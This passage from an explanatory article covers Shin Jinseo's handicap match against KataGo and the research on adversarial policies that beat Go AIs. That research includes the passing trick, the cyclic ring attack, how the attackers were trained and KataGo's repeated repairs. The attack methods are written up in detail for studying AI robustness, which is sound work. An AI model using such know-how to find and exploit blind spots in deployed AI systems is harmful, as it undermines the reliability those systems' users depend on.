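where Φ is the share of the bell curve below the value in brackets. Imagine that Shin leads by 9 points in a messy position, where he expects to lose 4 more but could easily lose 10. With *s* = 6 his chance is about 80%. Now suppose he can pay 2 points to settle the position. His lead falls to 7, but his expected further loss falls to 2.5 and *s* also falls to 2.5. His chance rises to 96%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a move can be a mistake by KataGo's point count and still be the right move for the person playing it.

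Players have always done this with a lead, and KataGo's training produces a version of it. In some training games, Wu started one copy of the program behind in stones or komi but let it search more than its opponent. He guessed that the copy with the lead, which searched less, would learn to give up small parts of that lead when keeping them required sharper play. Shin seems to have learned much the same strategy through practice.

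It is hard to judge how many points to give up deliberately. A player who gives up too many will lose his lead before the game ends, because he will also lose points by mistake. Morse even thinks that Shin calculated individual lines better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage is in judgment. Shin can read out two lines that leave him ahead by 7 and 9 points, but he can't reliably tell which one gives the larger lead, while KataGo can. The claim about calculation is hard to reconcile with the first game, which Shin lost in a fight, but it helps explain why he did so well once the positions became simple enough to count.

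### Did KataGo use handicap mode?

Handicap mode comes from the same uneven training games, in which Wu gave the network an input showing which side had more search. The network learned to make the game messy when it had more search and to play solidly when it had less. The setting's technical name is playout doubling advantage, meaning the number of times the weaker side's search must be doubled to match the stronger side's. For example, 800 visits against 50 is an advantage of four doublings. With the setting on in a real game, KataGo searches as much as before, but its network evaluates each position as if a stronger player were facing a weaker one.

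The move that surprised Shin in the first game looks like a product of this setting. It gave up about a point and immediately took him out of familiar territory, as strong players often do when giving a handicap. Morse said the move made him believe handicap mode was on. But elsewhere in the same interview, he said KataGo played without it, and that the move was astoundingly unlikely in that case. KataGo's search includes a little randomness, but he thought it was hardly enough to explain such a move.

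The next two games suggest that the setting was off or weak. In the second game KataGo invaded a corner early and let Shin settle a quarter of the board. Wu had noticed in 2020 that his new network no longer opened handicap games by invading every corner, perhaps because that made the game too easy for the weaker side. He was describing an older network and games with larger handicaps, so this is only weak evidence. After the third game Shin said that KataGo didn't gamble even when it was behind, and handicap mode should make it more willing to do so.

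Someone may have changed the handicap mode setting after the first game, or Tygem may have varied KataGo's openings some other way. The match reports that describe the clocks and hardware don't mention handicap mode. If it was on only in the first game, Shin lost the game with it on and won the two with it off. That would make the result much less surprising, but it is a guess based on one strange move.

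### How much can three games show?

If Shin's chance in each game had been the 10% that Morse gives for professionals with two stones against Fine Art, he would have won at least two out of three only 2.8% of the time:

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

So the match is fairly good evidence that 10% was too low for Shin under these conditions, but much weaker evidence for any particular higher number, as the following table shows.

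| Shin's chance in each game | Chance of winning two or more of three |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 10.4% |
| 30% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 65% | 71.8% |

A player with a 30% chance per game, who would clearly need a larger handicap, still wins such a match more than one time in five. If every value of Shin's chance per game, *p*, was equally likely beforehand, then after two wins and a loss the probability of each value is proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*). The average is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 93%, and the probability that Shin was the favourite is only 69%.

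Given how badly other professionals had done, it was reasonable before the match to consider low values more likely than high ones. Someone who thought then that a 10% chance of winning each game was four times as likely as a 50% chance should now consider 50% about three and a half times as likely as 10%, because winning exactly two games is about 14 times as likely at 50%. But the calculation treats the games as identical trials, whereas Shin learned from his defeat and changed his opening, and KataGo's settings may have changed too.

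*Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, a course on the match for amateur players (Efimenko, 2026), described the two stones and the extra time as an attempt to give both sides roughly equal chances. If it succeeded, a win by either side in the three-game match would not have been a shock. Most observers expected Shin to do much worse than that, and the Korea Times reported that many experts would have considered a single win a success.

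Shin said he still couldn't claim with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap, and that his result did not compare with Lee Sedol's win over AlphaGo in an even game. His caution on the first point is justified, because the 95% interval for his win rate starts at 19%, so he could easily be the weaker side even with the handicap.

### Could Shin have played a close even game?

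Shin began the third game 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so he lost only 7 points to KataGo over the game. Moving first is worth about that much, so Morse observed that Shin might have finished about level without handicap stones if he had played Black and given no komi. But he added that he didn't think this was really true.

His doubt is reasonable, because a game without komi is not even. Black keeps the whole advantage of moving first. With normal komi, a loss of 7 points would mean losing the game by about 7. KataGo could beat Shin nearly every time without winning by a large margin. If his losses in quiet games averaged 7 points with a standard deviation of 2.5, the formula above would give him about one win in 400 even games.

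The third game was also his best by a wide margin.

| Game | Moves | Result for Shin | Points lost from the 18.5-point start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 245 | resigned when 28.8 behind | 47.3 |
| 2 | 290 | won by 4.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 221 | won by 11.5 | 7 |

His average loss over the match was almost 23 points, which is more than the head start. That average overstates KataGo's advantage, because Shin took desperate risks in the first game once he was losing, but the 7-point figure understates it just as badly.

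In one respect the 7 points make Shin look worse than he was, because he gave up some of them deliberately to avoid complicated positions. In an even game he would have tried to keep those points, but he would then have had to accept the complications. In the formula, reducing *s* helps only when *L* is greater than *m*. A player who starts level and expects to lose points needs more variation, because a quiet game leads to a small but almost certain defeat. Shin said after the match that he had won by protecting his lead, but that in an even game he would have to return to his usual fighting style and create complications. Before the match, he estimated that a fighting game gave him less than a 10% chance of winning even with two stones on the board.

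### The settings or the player?

Shin's strength and preparation partly explain the surprising result. Seoul Shinmun reported that KataGo had repeatedly beaten professionals in practice games when they had a two-stone handicap, and that some had lost even with four stones. Shin was ranked first in the world by a clear margin and prepared specifically for KataGo. International Business Times wrote that he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice, even with two stones, but Shin's own account, that he won more often as he prepared, is better evidence.

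The joseki in the second game supports Park's view that ten years of study with programs made the result possible, since Shin used what programs had taught players to reduce the open area of the board against KataGo. Shin agreed that programs had greatly improved people's openings and endgames, but he thought the middle game still decided the result. The match can't show how a player without that study would have done, so Park's view remains a professional's guess.

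The settings probably mattered as well. Shin averaged about 100 seconds a move in the second game, not much more than the one minute professionals usually get against Fine Art. But he could save time in the opening for the central fight, and he said this was why he dared to cut. KataGo had 20 seconds for every move, however hard the position. Morse said that people who ran KataGo at home with much more search found different moves in that fight, and that some of them thought the match version's play looked suspicious. He suspected that KataGo in handicap mode would have made the fight harder for Shin and might have won the game.

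Handicap mode may matter more than general strength if KataGo already plays almost perfectly. Morse believes a perfect player would gain at most one full stone (14 points) against it, and perhaps only 7 points. He bases this on how small the errors look when KataGo plays itself. This is weak evidence, because two copies of a program may make the same mistakes, so neither exploits them. But if he is right, KataGo can't gain much more against people by losing fewer points itself. It would have to get better at making people lose points, which is the purpose of handicap mode.

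No one has tested Shin against KataGo with these settings changed one at a time, so there is no good way to separate their effects from those of his preparation. The best evidence that preparation mattered is his improvement in practice, while the odd opening and defeat in the first game are the best evidence that he might have lost the match to a program that took more risks. According to Morse, Shin did not use the cyclic attack that had beaten KataGo in even games in 2023.

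### Claims of a first, and a possible rematch

Several newspapers presented the match or Shin's win as a first, and some of their claims were wrong. Korea JoongAng Daily called it the first showdown between a human and a Go program in a decade, but Ke Jie had played a match in 2017, Lee Sedol had played a handicap match against HanDol in 2019, and seven professionals had played GreenSpot in Seoul three months earlier. Seoul Shinmun wrote that Shin was the first to beat KataGo in an official game. Whether that is true depends on what counts as official, because Nakane Naoyuki had beaten KataGo in 2024 with larger handicaps.

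PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap. The professionals who faced GreenSpot had also won their series, but as a group and mostly with far more stones. The Korea Times was more careful, calling Shin the first to win an official match against KataGo under the tournament's handicap format. No other individual is known to have won a series against a top program with as few as two stones. Lee came closest, winning one of his two games with that handicap against the weaker HanDol.

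Yangcheng Evening News was less impressed by the win, and wrote after the second game that people were still at an obvious disadvantage. When a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group alone, its opponent has to assume that it has a good continuation, which affects the opponent's nerves and choice of moves. Strong players therefore have to avoid fights to keep the lead a handicap gives them. Shin's second game is a partial exception, but he began the fight in that game with a large lead and plenty of time.

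Morse heard at the US Go Congress that the match's sponsors, wealthy Korean Go fans, hope to hold one every year between KataGo and the world's top-ranked player. He expects KataGo to get stronger settings next time, perhaps with pondering and handicap mode on and the handicap still at two stones. If Shin won again, Morse thought the sponsors might turn both settings back off and try a game without handicap stones or komi. Shin was reluctant to discuss whether the handicap should change. If the sponsors turn on both settings at once and Shin loses, it will be clear that two stones are no longer enough, but not which setting made the difference.

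## How did an amateur beat KataGo without a handicap?

Three years before Shin won his match with two extra stones, an amateur repeatedly beat KataGo in even games. Kellin Pelrine, whom the American Go Association placed one level below the top amateur ranking, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on the online server KGS in early 2023. He used the cyclic attack, in which KataGo builds a ring of stones and defends it too late. Pelrine had learned the attack from the games of another program, which he and his colleagues had trained solely to beat KataGo.

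### Training a program to beat one opponent

KataGo improves by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, instead trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, called the victim, which did not learn from the games. The attacker started as a small network that played at random, and it learned only from positions where it was its turn to move. Learning from the victim's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo, when the aim was to find moves that KataGo handles badly. The attacker could run the victim's network on any position, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network. During a game it could only place stones or pass.

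The researchers also changed how the attacking program searches. In self-play, a program searches as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. The attacker's search instead drew KataGo's replies at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's own policy network. Suppose, as an invented example, that a trap wins unless the opponent finds one particular reply, and KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of only 2%. A search that assumes strong replies would put the trap's chance of winning near zero, but the attacker's search would put it at about 98%. The attacker therefore learned to play moves that would lose against almost anyone else.

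This shortcut treats KataGo as if it played without search. The team also tried a version that ran KataGo's full search at each of its turns, which predicts its replies better but takes far more computing time.

The attacker started as a random network, which has no chance against a strong version of KataGo, so it trained first against early, weak versions. Whenever it won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger one. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, the team gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits, requiring a 75% win rate before each increase. Training took about a million games and about 14% of the computing power used to train the KataGo version it attacked, which had played 57 million games. FAR AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary by the non-profit that Gleave leads, gives 94 wins in 100 games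 using 8% of the computing power. Those figures match an earlier stage of the same training run.

### The passing trick

The first version of the paper, from November 2022, described a simpler attack that involved no large capture. When two people finish a game, they agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting, but the computer rules in these games had no such step. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones through the area that KataGo controlled. A human opponent would have called those stones dead, but under these rules they stopped KataGo from counting the area around them. If KataGo passed before capturing them, the attacker passed too and won.

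Against KataGo without search, this worked in 1,047 of 1,048 games. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, when one more pass would end the game with KataGo losing by 86.

Some observers suspected that KataGo had passed because it was following human scoring customs. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off all such options and used rules that KataGo had trained on. KataGo did lose under those rules, but the passing attack is weak evidence about the gap between programs and people. It stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move, fewer than the 128 or so that the researchers estimated it needs to play better than the best humans. They also wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it has legal moves outside its secure territory, and the patched version won all 1,000 of its games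 against the passing attacker.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and this one found the cyclic attack.

### The cyclic attack on the board

A surrounded group of stones is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The opponent can capture a surrounded group without two eyes by filling its liberties, unless the group's owner first captures some of the stones around it.

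The explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), published on the forum LessWrong, describes a method human players can use. The attacker first makes a small group inside KataGo's area, with barely enough room for two eyes. KataGo surrounds this bait, and the surrounding stones link up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. This outer wall doesn't need eyes, as long as it cuts the ring off from KataGo's other stones. Next, the attacker starts to fill the ring's liberties. KataGo could often save the ring with one simple move, but it plays elsewhere, usually to add a few points to an already large lead.

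Dead-looking stones also work as bait, because they come back to life if the attacker captures the ring around them first. The attacking program often used such bait. In FAR AI's *Game analysis*, Pelrine explained one example from a game against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. The attacker, playing White, opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own winning chances at above 90% by move 9. On move 20 the attacker began a square group of four stones that any strong player would consider dead. Most of its other moves were close to the edge, which left KataGo in control of the centre. Pelrine suspected that this helped the attacker later, because KataGo often ignores moves in areas where it is already strong.

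From move 74, the attacker slowly walled in the ring of stones around the square. KataGo had more than 100 moves to react. Pelrine thought even someone who had played for a few months might have found a saving move. After the attacker's move 189, the ring could no longer escape, and the attacker eventually won by 83.5 points.

In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture. Sometimes it swung back and forth. In one game with 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% again at move 254. It reversed three more times before the attacker captured the ring at move 273. If KataGo had just been too optimistic about a difficult fight, it would probably have become less confident as the fight went on.

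### Results, and the effect of more search

The attacker used 600 visits per move in all of the following matches.

| Opponent | Opponent's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| KataGo, patched against passing | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, patched against passing | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
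| KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player, according to FAR AI's *Cyclic attack*, so the first two rows alone would be unremarkable. The rows with 4,096 visits matter more, because KataGo is then much stronger than any human in ordinary games. Ten million visits is far more search than anyone uses in practice. It takes over an hour per move on good home hardware and is almost 400 times the 26,000 variations that KataGo reportedly searched per move against Shin. With only 50 games at each setting, the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, but the fall from 97% is too large to be chance.

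Search helps when it reaches the capture, because the network evaluates the board correctly once the ring is gone. Before that point, the network makes the same error in most of the positions searched. Pelrine tested this with ten games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits, taking from each the last position in which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a correct move in eight of the ten positions.

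The attacker that lost so rarely at 4,096 visits had also trained against more search, and it had learned to hide the danger better. In its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the last chance to save the ring came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in an earlier attacker's wins against 1,600 visits. Pelrine also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and let it search each one with a billion, but it still chose a losing move every time.

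The attacker probably lost some games through its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that in five of its nine losses to KataGo with a million visits, the attacker had trapped the ring and then let it escape. When they used the search that takes more compute but predicts KataGo's replies more accurately, the attacker found the right move in all five positions.

The low scores against Leela Zero (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo (3.5%) mostly measure how well an attacker trained for one program works on another, so they don't show that either program is safe from this type of attack. The attacker had never trained against either program, and its search predicted their replies as if they were KataGo. David Wu, KataGo's developer, tried ring positions on both programs and found that both misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did.

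### Why KataGo misjudges rings

The leading explanation comes from Wu, in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To judge whether a long group is in danger, the network has to pass information along it one step at a time. Wu thinks the network learned to do this by keeping a running total of liberties, adding each stone's own liberties to the total from its neighbour and passing the result on.

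This works for a line of stones, even one with branches, because the count never returns to a stone it has already passed. In a ring, the count can go round more than once. If the ring has five liberties, going round twice gives a count of ten, and the group looks much safer than it is. A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than one in a thousand games, so self-play did little to train the network in the harder method.

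There is good evidence that the ring shape itself causes the error. Wu edited positions that KataGo misjudged, breaking the ring but keeping the inner group surrounded, and the error usually disappeared. Wang and colleagues made similar edits, sometimes by changing the colour of a single stone, and compared the network's internal activity before and after. The clearest differences were in two of the 256 channels in one late layer. Those two channels also differed most between the original network and a later version trained on ring positions.

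In December 2022, Wu had KataGo start about 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. Within two months, its judgment of many of these positions improved dramatically, though a retrained attacker later beat the new versions too. The improvement from so few examples is further evidence that a lack of them was probably part of the original problem.

The evidence that KataGo counts liberties twice is weaker. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum discussion from February 2023, RobertJasiek objected that nobody had reverse-engineered the network to see which concepts it uses. Wu agreed that his own account was "definitely" not proven, though elsewhere he said he was more than 70% confident that it was broadly right. The differences between channels show where the network handles rings differently, but not what it calculates there. KataGo also receives some liberty counts from a conventional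 algorithm, so it shouldn't need to work out all of them itself. Wu's account could still be right if those counts don't help much with large groups, or if the network makes the same mistake with eyes.

The LessWrong explainer raised a different doubt, because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo fails on such problems only when there is a large ring. His reply convincingly links the failure to the ring, but many other faulty methods would also fail only on rings.

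### Pelrine's games

After studying the attacker's games, Pelrine used the method himself, without computer help during play. FAR AI's *Human games* lists the results.

| Opponent | Strength or visits | Stones given to the program | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo | 9 dan on KGS | none | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | 9 dan on KGS | 9 | won |
| KataGo, with a network trained for a tournament | 100,000 visits | none | won |
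| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | none | won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | none | won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. FAR AI gives its rank but not its visits per move, which makes the 14 wins harder to compare with the attacker's results. The games at 100,000 visits don't have this problem, but a single win is weak evidence of how often the method works. Even the longer series give only a rough estimate of Pelrine's true win rate. With 14 wins in 15 games, it could be anywhere between about 68% and 99.8%, and with 6 in 9 against Leela Zero, it could be between 30% and 93%.

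In his win against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had set up the inner group by move 36. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to complete the ring around it. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned after move 210. Throughout the game, he had to judge whether capturing the ring would gain enough points to win, which takes skill at Go. In his one loss to JBXKata005, he captured the ring as usual, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

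The nine-stone game shows how much such a capture can be worth. By the rough formula used for the handicap matches, nine stones with half a point of komi put the bot about 118 points ahead. When a player captures stones and keeps the space they occupied, each point in that space goes from one side to the other, which changes the margin by two. A capture covering 60 points is worth about 120, enough to erase the handicap. FAR AI notes that a top human player with a nine-stone handicap would almost never lose to anyone.

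Pelrine may not have been the first person to use the attack. In the forum discussion that RobertJasiek started, gennan wrote that a much weaker amateur, ranked 5 kyu, had reported exploiting the same weakness on another server two months earlier. Wang and colleagues report that others have since repeated the attack against the Go programs Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's Fine Art.

News reports stressed that a computer had found the method, and TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* suggested that this might tarnish the human victory. The American Go Association's notice repeated the claim, which is not quite right, that the flaw was previously unknown. Wu said in the forum discussion that he had tested several programs on ring-shaped groups when the weakness was first noticed, around 2020 or 2021. But nobody had known how to create such positions reliably against strong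 search until the trained attacker found a way.

### A novice beats the attacker

The attacker is a very poor Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also put it on KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games it predicted its opponents' replies as if they were KataGo. That may have weakened its play, but probably not by much, because the attacker does worse even against other versions of KataGo.

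A novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who would beat the novice. Elo ratings can't represent such non-transitive results, which go in a circle as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo with only 512 visits would be rated about 4,500 on a scale where the best human had 3,845. A 97.3% win rate is a lead of about 620 points, so the attacker's results against KataGo with 4,096 visits would put it above 5,100. That is more than 1,200 points ahead of the world's top player, although its results against people put it among the beginners.

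Researchers had some reason to expect that this would not happen at such a high level. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger. Self-play should also remove weaknesses that are easy to find, because each copy of the program would exploit them in the other. But this only works if one copy finds the weakness. If both copies evaluate a ring of stones as safe, they are unlikely to attack it and may never play the games that would correct the mistake.

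The circle also complicates the team's estimate of KataGo's strength. They reached 4,500 by adding rating gaps between several programs, starting from ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against four top-30 professionals. This method assumes that results are transitive. The broad conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the handicap games show separately that professionals lose to KataGo with ordinary play.

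### Is KataGo superhuman?

The LessWrong explainer argued that no Go program was superhuman, because the match scores showed that strong amateurs could beat the best ones. It first claimed that Go was no longer "solved", but its author changed the title after readers pointed out that solving a game means working out the result of perfect play. One of those readers also called the original framing misleading, because people had shown only that they could carry out a strategy that a computer found with 7 to 14% of KataGo's training budget.

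The author replied that players always prepare with help from others. If a chess player studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer, finds a flaw in one of his openings and beats him with it, nobody says the computer won. The reader thought it would be different if someone had found the flaw by querying a simulation of Carlsen millions of times. But Pelrine couldn't memorise a winning game in advance. He had to apply a general idea to new positions each time, so it seems fair to call the wins his own.

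Whether these losses make KataGo less than superhuman is a separate question. Pelrine could win repeatedly partly because the bot didn't learn from its defeats. A professional who lost a large ring of stones to an amateur might lose that game, but would watch for rings in the next one. The 14–1 score therefore reflects games between a player who knew his opponent's weakness and a program that could not adjust.

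A human professional, however, would hardly ever miss the danger. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote in *David beats Go-liath* that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo deeply understood Go. KataGo's failure to recognize the danger to rings is a good example for him, since liberties are among the first things a beginner learns. But the same network evaluates the liberties of ordinary groups well enough to beat every professional. It has learned a rule that works in almost all games but fails in a specific type of position, and that failure is too narrow to show that the rest of its play lacks understanding.

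The researchers used the word "superhuman" in different ways. Their paper's title describes KataGo as superhuman. Stuart Russell, a co-author, told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines", according to *Man Beats AI at Go*, a forum copy of the newspaper's report. Scientific American later used the phrase "seemingly superhuman".

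This disagreement is mostly about which opponents a superhuman program has to beat. In 2023, KataGo was far stronger than any human playing ordinary Go. If a superhuman program must also beat people who have studied its weaknesses, KataGo was not superhuman, even when it searched far more than it normally does. In principle, any professional could have learned the same attack and beaten KataGo with no handicap, without improving at any other part of Go.

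## Does the attack on Go programs still work?

KataGo's developers made the original attacker almost useless within months by adding ring positions to the program's training. But researchers then trained new attackers against repaired networks, the latest of which dated from May 2024, and these attackers learned to win again. Pelrine also beat a repaired network himself in July 2024, though he needed more attempts than before. KataGo has since moved to stronger networks, and these results don't show how well those would resist such attacks.

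### What KataGo's own repair stopped

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that David Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. The first were hand-written imitations of the original attacker's strategy. He later added other arrangements of the ring that online players had found, and the share of training games starting from such positions grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent.

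This worked well against the original attacker, which had won all 1,000 games against the 2022 network without search. According to FAR AI's *Early adversarial training*, a network released in May 2023 beat the same attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94%), also without search.

The researchers then trained the attacker further, this time against the May 2023 network. The attacker moved the ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side and won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo had 100,000 visits, the attacker won 7 of 40 games (17.5%), though with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 33%. Before the repair, the original attacker had won 82% of its games against KataGo with a million visits, so KataGo had gained some protection even against an attacker trained to get around the repair.

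### More of the same training

Five months of training on ring positions may have been too little. Tseng's team, which included several of the people behind the original attack, tested this on two later KataGo networks. They estimated that the December 2023 network had received 3.3 times as much of this training as the May 2023 one, and the May 2024 network 4.7 times as much. They trained new attackers by the same method as before and again gave them 600 visits per move, but usually started from an older attacker to save time.

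The first of these won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Training it, including the older attackers it started from, took 13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The team called it the continuous attacker because they kept updating the KataGo network it practised against. The attacker built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original attacker had varied its shapes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's extra training blocked many versions of the attack and left only a few that worked reliably.

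The researchers started another attacker from an early version that did not yet use rings, hoping it would find a different weakness. It found what they call the gift attack, in which KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones for nothing. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier whole-board position. This saves a group of the attacker's stones that should have been dead. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids, and the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule.

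The gift attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and training it took 6% of the compute used to train KataGo. By the team's estimate, that network plays better than any human with only 64 visits. But the attack rapidly stops working above about 1,000 visits, probably because KataGo needs to search only a few moves ahead to detect the danger. With a ring, the danger can be much further ahead.

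In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. Tseng's team then trained a new attacker against the May 2024 network. The new attacker built larger, oblong rings and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

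Most of the computation behind this attacker went into training its predecessors. The additional training took the equivalent of 293 days on a single V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 days used to train the KataGo network it beat. That was enough to defeat the latest repair, and the team stopped while the attacker was still improving. KataGo remained vulnerable even at 65,536 visits, about two and a half times the 26,000 variations it reportedly considered per move against Shin.

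### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions can only prepare KataGo for rings that somebody has already noticed. The team's second defence instead trained KataGo and the attacker automatically, in turns. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. When KataGo stopped improving, the team froze it and trained the attacker to beat the new version.

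After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The team then trained the latest attacker once more, without training the defender against the result. This final attacker won 59% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the attacker had never faced more than 512 visits in training. Training the final attacker took 26% of the compute used to train the defender and the earlier attackers.

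Two more attackers had no access to the versions of KataGo from the intermediate rounds. One leaves many of its own stones in atari, where KataGo could capture them on its next move. KataGo could save its ring by making one of those captures but connects its stones instead. This attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits and 4% when it used 4,096. The other, described in FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training*, passes on its first few turns before building a ring. It won 91.5% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Both attackers still won more than half their games when the team cut their search from 600 visits to 64, so their extra search over KataGo's 512 visits doesn't explain their success.

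The final attacker showed that the nine-round defender wasn't safe at 4,096 visits, though it would have looked fairly safe if the team had trained only those two attackers. The researchers couldn't predict which training runs would produce an attacker that works against deep search. The original attacker made little progress for the equivalent of several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. So an attacker's failure is only weak evidence that the network is safe.

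Each round of defence took much less computing than the attack that followed. All nine rounds together took the equivalent of 282 processor-days, while the attacks took 5,114, or 18 times as much. KataGo learned to handle each version of the attack but then lost to the next, even though all the versions would look much alike to a person. The difference in computing would have favoured the defence if KataGo had learned a general rule about rings instead. Tseng and colleagues think a human who knew how to beat one of these attackers could almost certainly beat them all.

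The extra practice also made the defender somewhat weaker at normal Go. At 4,096 visits, it was about 107 rating points weaker than the 2022 network and lost 66% of their games. It was still far stronger than any person.

### A network that sees the whole board

Wu thought that KataGo counted a ring's liberties twice because its convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points. A transformer, the type of network used in large language models, can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. If the convolutional design was the cause, a Go program built on a transformer should not have the problem.

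The team trained a Go program from scratch through self-play, using a vision transformer, which divides the board into small square patches. They estimated that the program reached about the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. It was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same amount of computation.

To check the transformer's strength, the researchers paid two professionals to play it at 65,536 visits. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* lists the results. The transformer beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, by 12 points and split two fast games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan. Li won the first with the flying knife, the long joseki that Shin later used in his second game against KataGo. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed this joseki until the developers added positions from it to the training games, and the transformer's training had no such additions. Li agreed to avoid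 the joseki in the rematch and lost by 4 points. His win is a success for a professional, but the program he beat is roughly as strong as the top humans and much weaker than KataGo with the same search.

Without having trained against the transformer, the original ring attacker won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% against the transformer at 65,536 visits. The further training alone took 73% as much computation as training the transformer, a figure that is high mainly because the team trained the transformer so briefly.

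The experiment shows that the weakness doesn't require convolution, but Wu could still be right about how KataGo's own network goes wrong. A transformer might learn the same faulty way of counting, or a different one that also fails on rings. The ring shape mattered in at least one test. On a small 11-by-11 board, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 80% in a position that Black was winning. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered that estimate to 1.7%.

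Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which both copies of a program share the same blind spots. They didn't test another training method, and they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better. They cite another group's network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It handled a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but still had the weakness.

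The table gives the main results for the attackers trained against repaired or redesigned networks. The last column compares the total compute used to train each attacker with that used to train the network it attacked.

| Network | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring at the side | 47% at 4,096 visits; 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
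| KataGo, December 2023 | continuous | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | large ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine-round defender | stones left in atari | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Nine-round defender | passing first | 91.5% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Nine-round defender | final attacker | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | ring in the centre | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

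### Can a person still carry it out?

The programs with these win rates can run KataGo's network during the game to predict its replies. A person has to guess them, so an attack that works for a program may not work for a human. Pelrine tested this by studying the new attackers' games and then playing without computer help. FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* covers his three wins against KataGo's December 2023 network. The other win in the table was against the vision transformer.

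| Date of win | Attack | Opponent | Visits | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2024 | gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed |
| 19 May 2024 | continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | more than 20 attempts |
| 4 July 2024 | large ring | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | won on the third attempt |
| unknown | ring | Vision transformer | 65,536 | easiest of the four |

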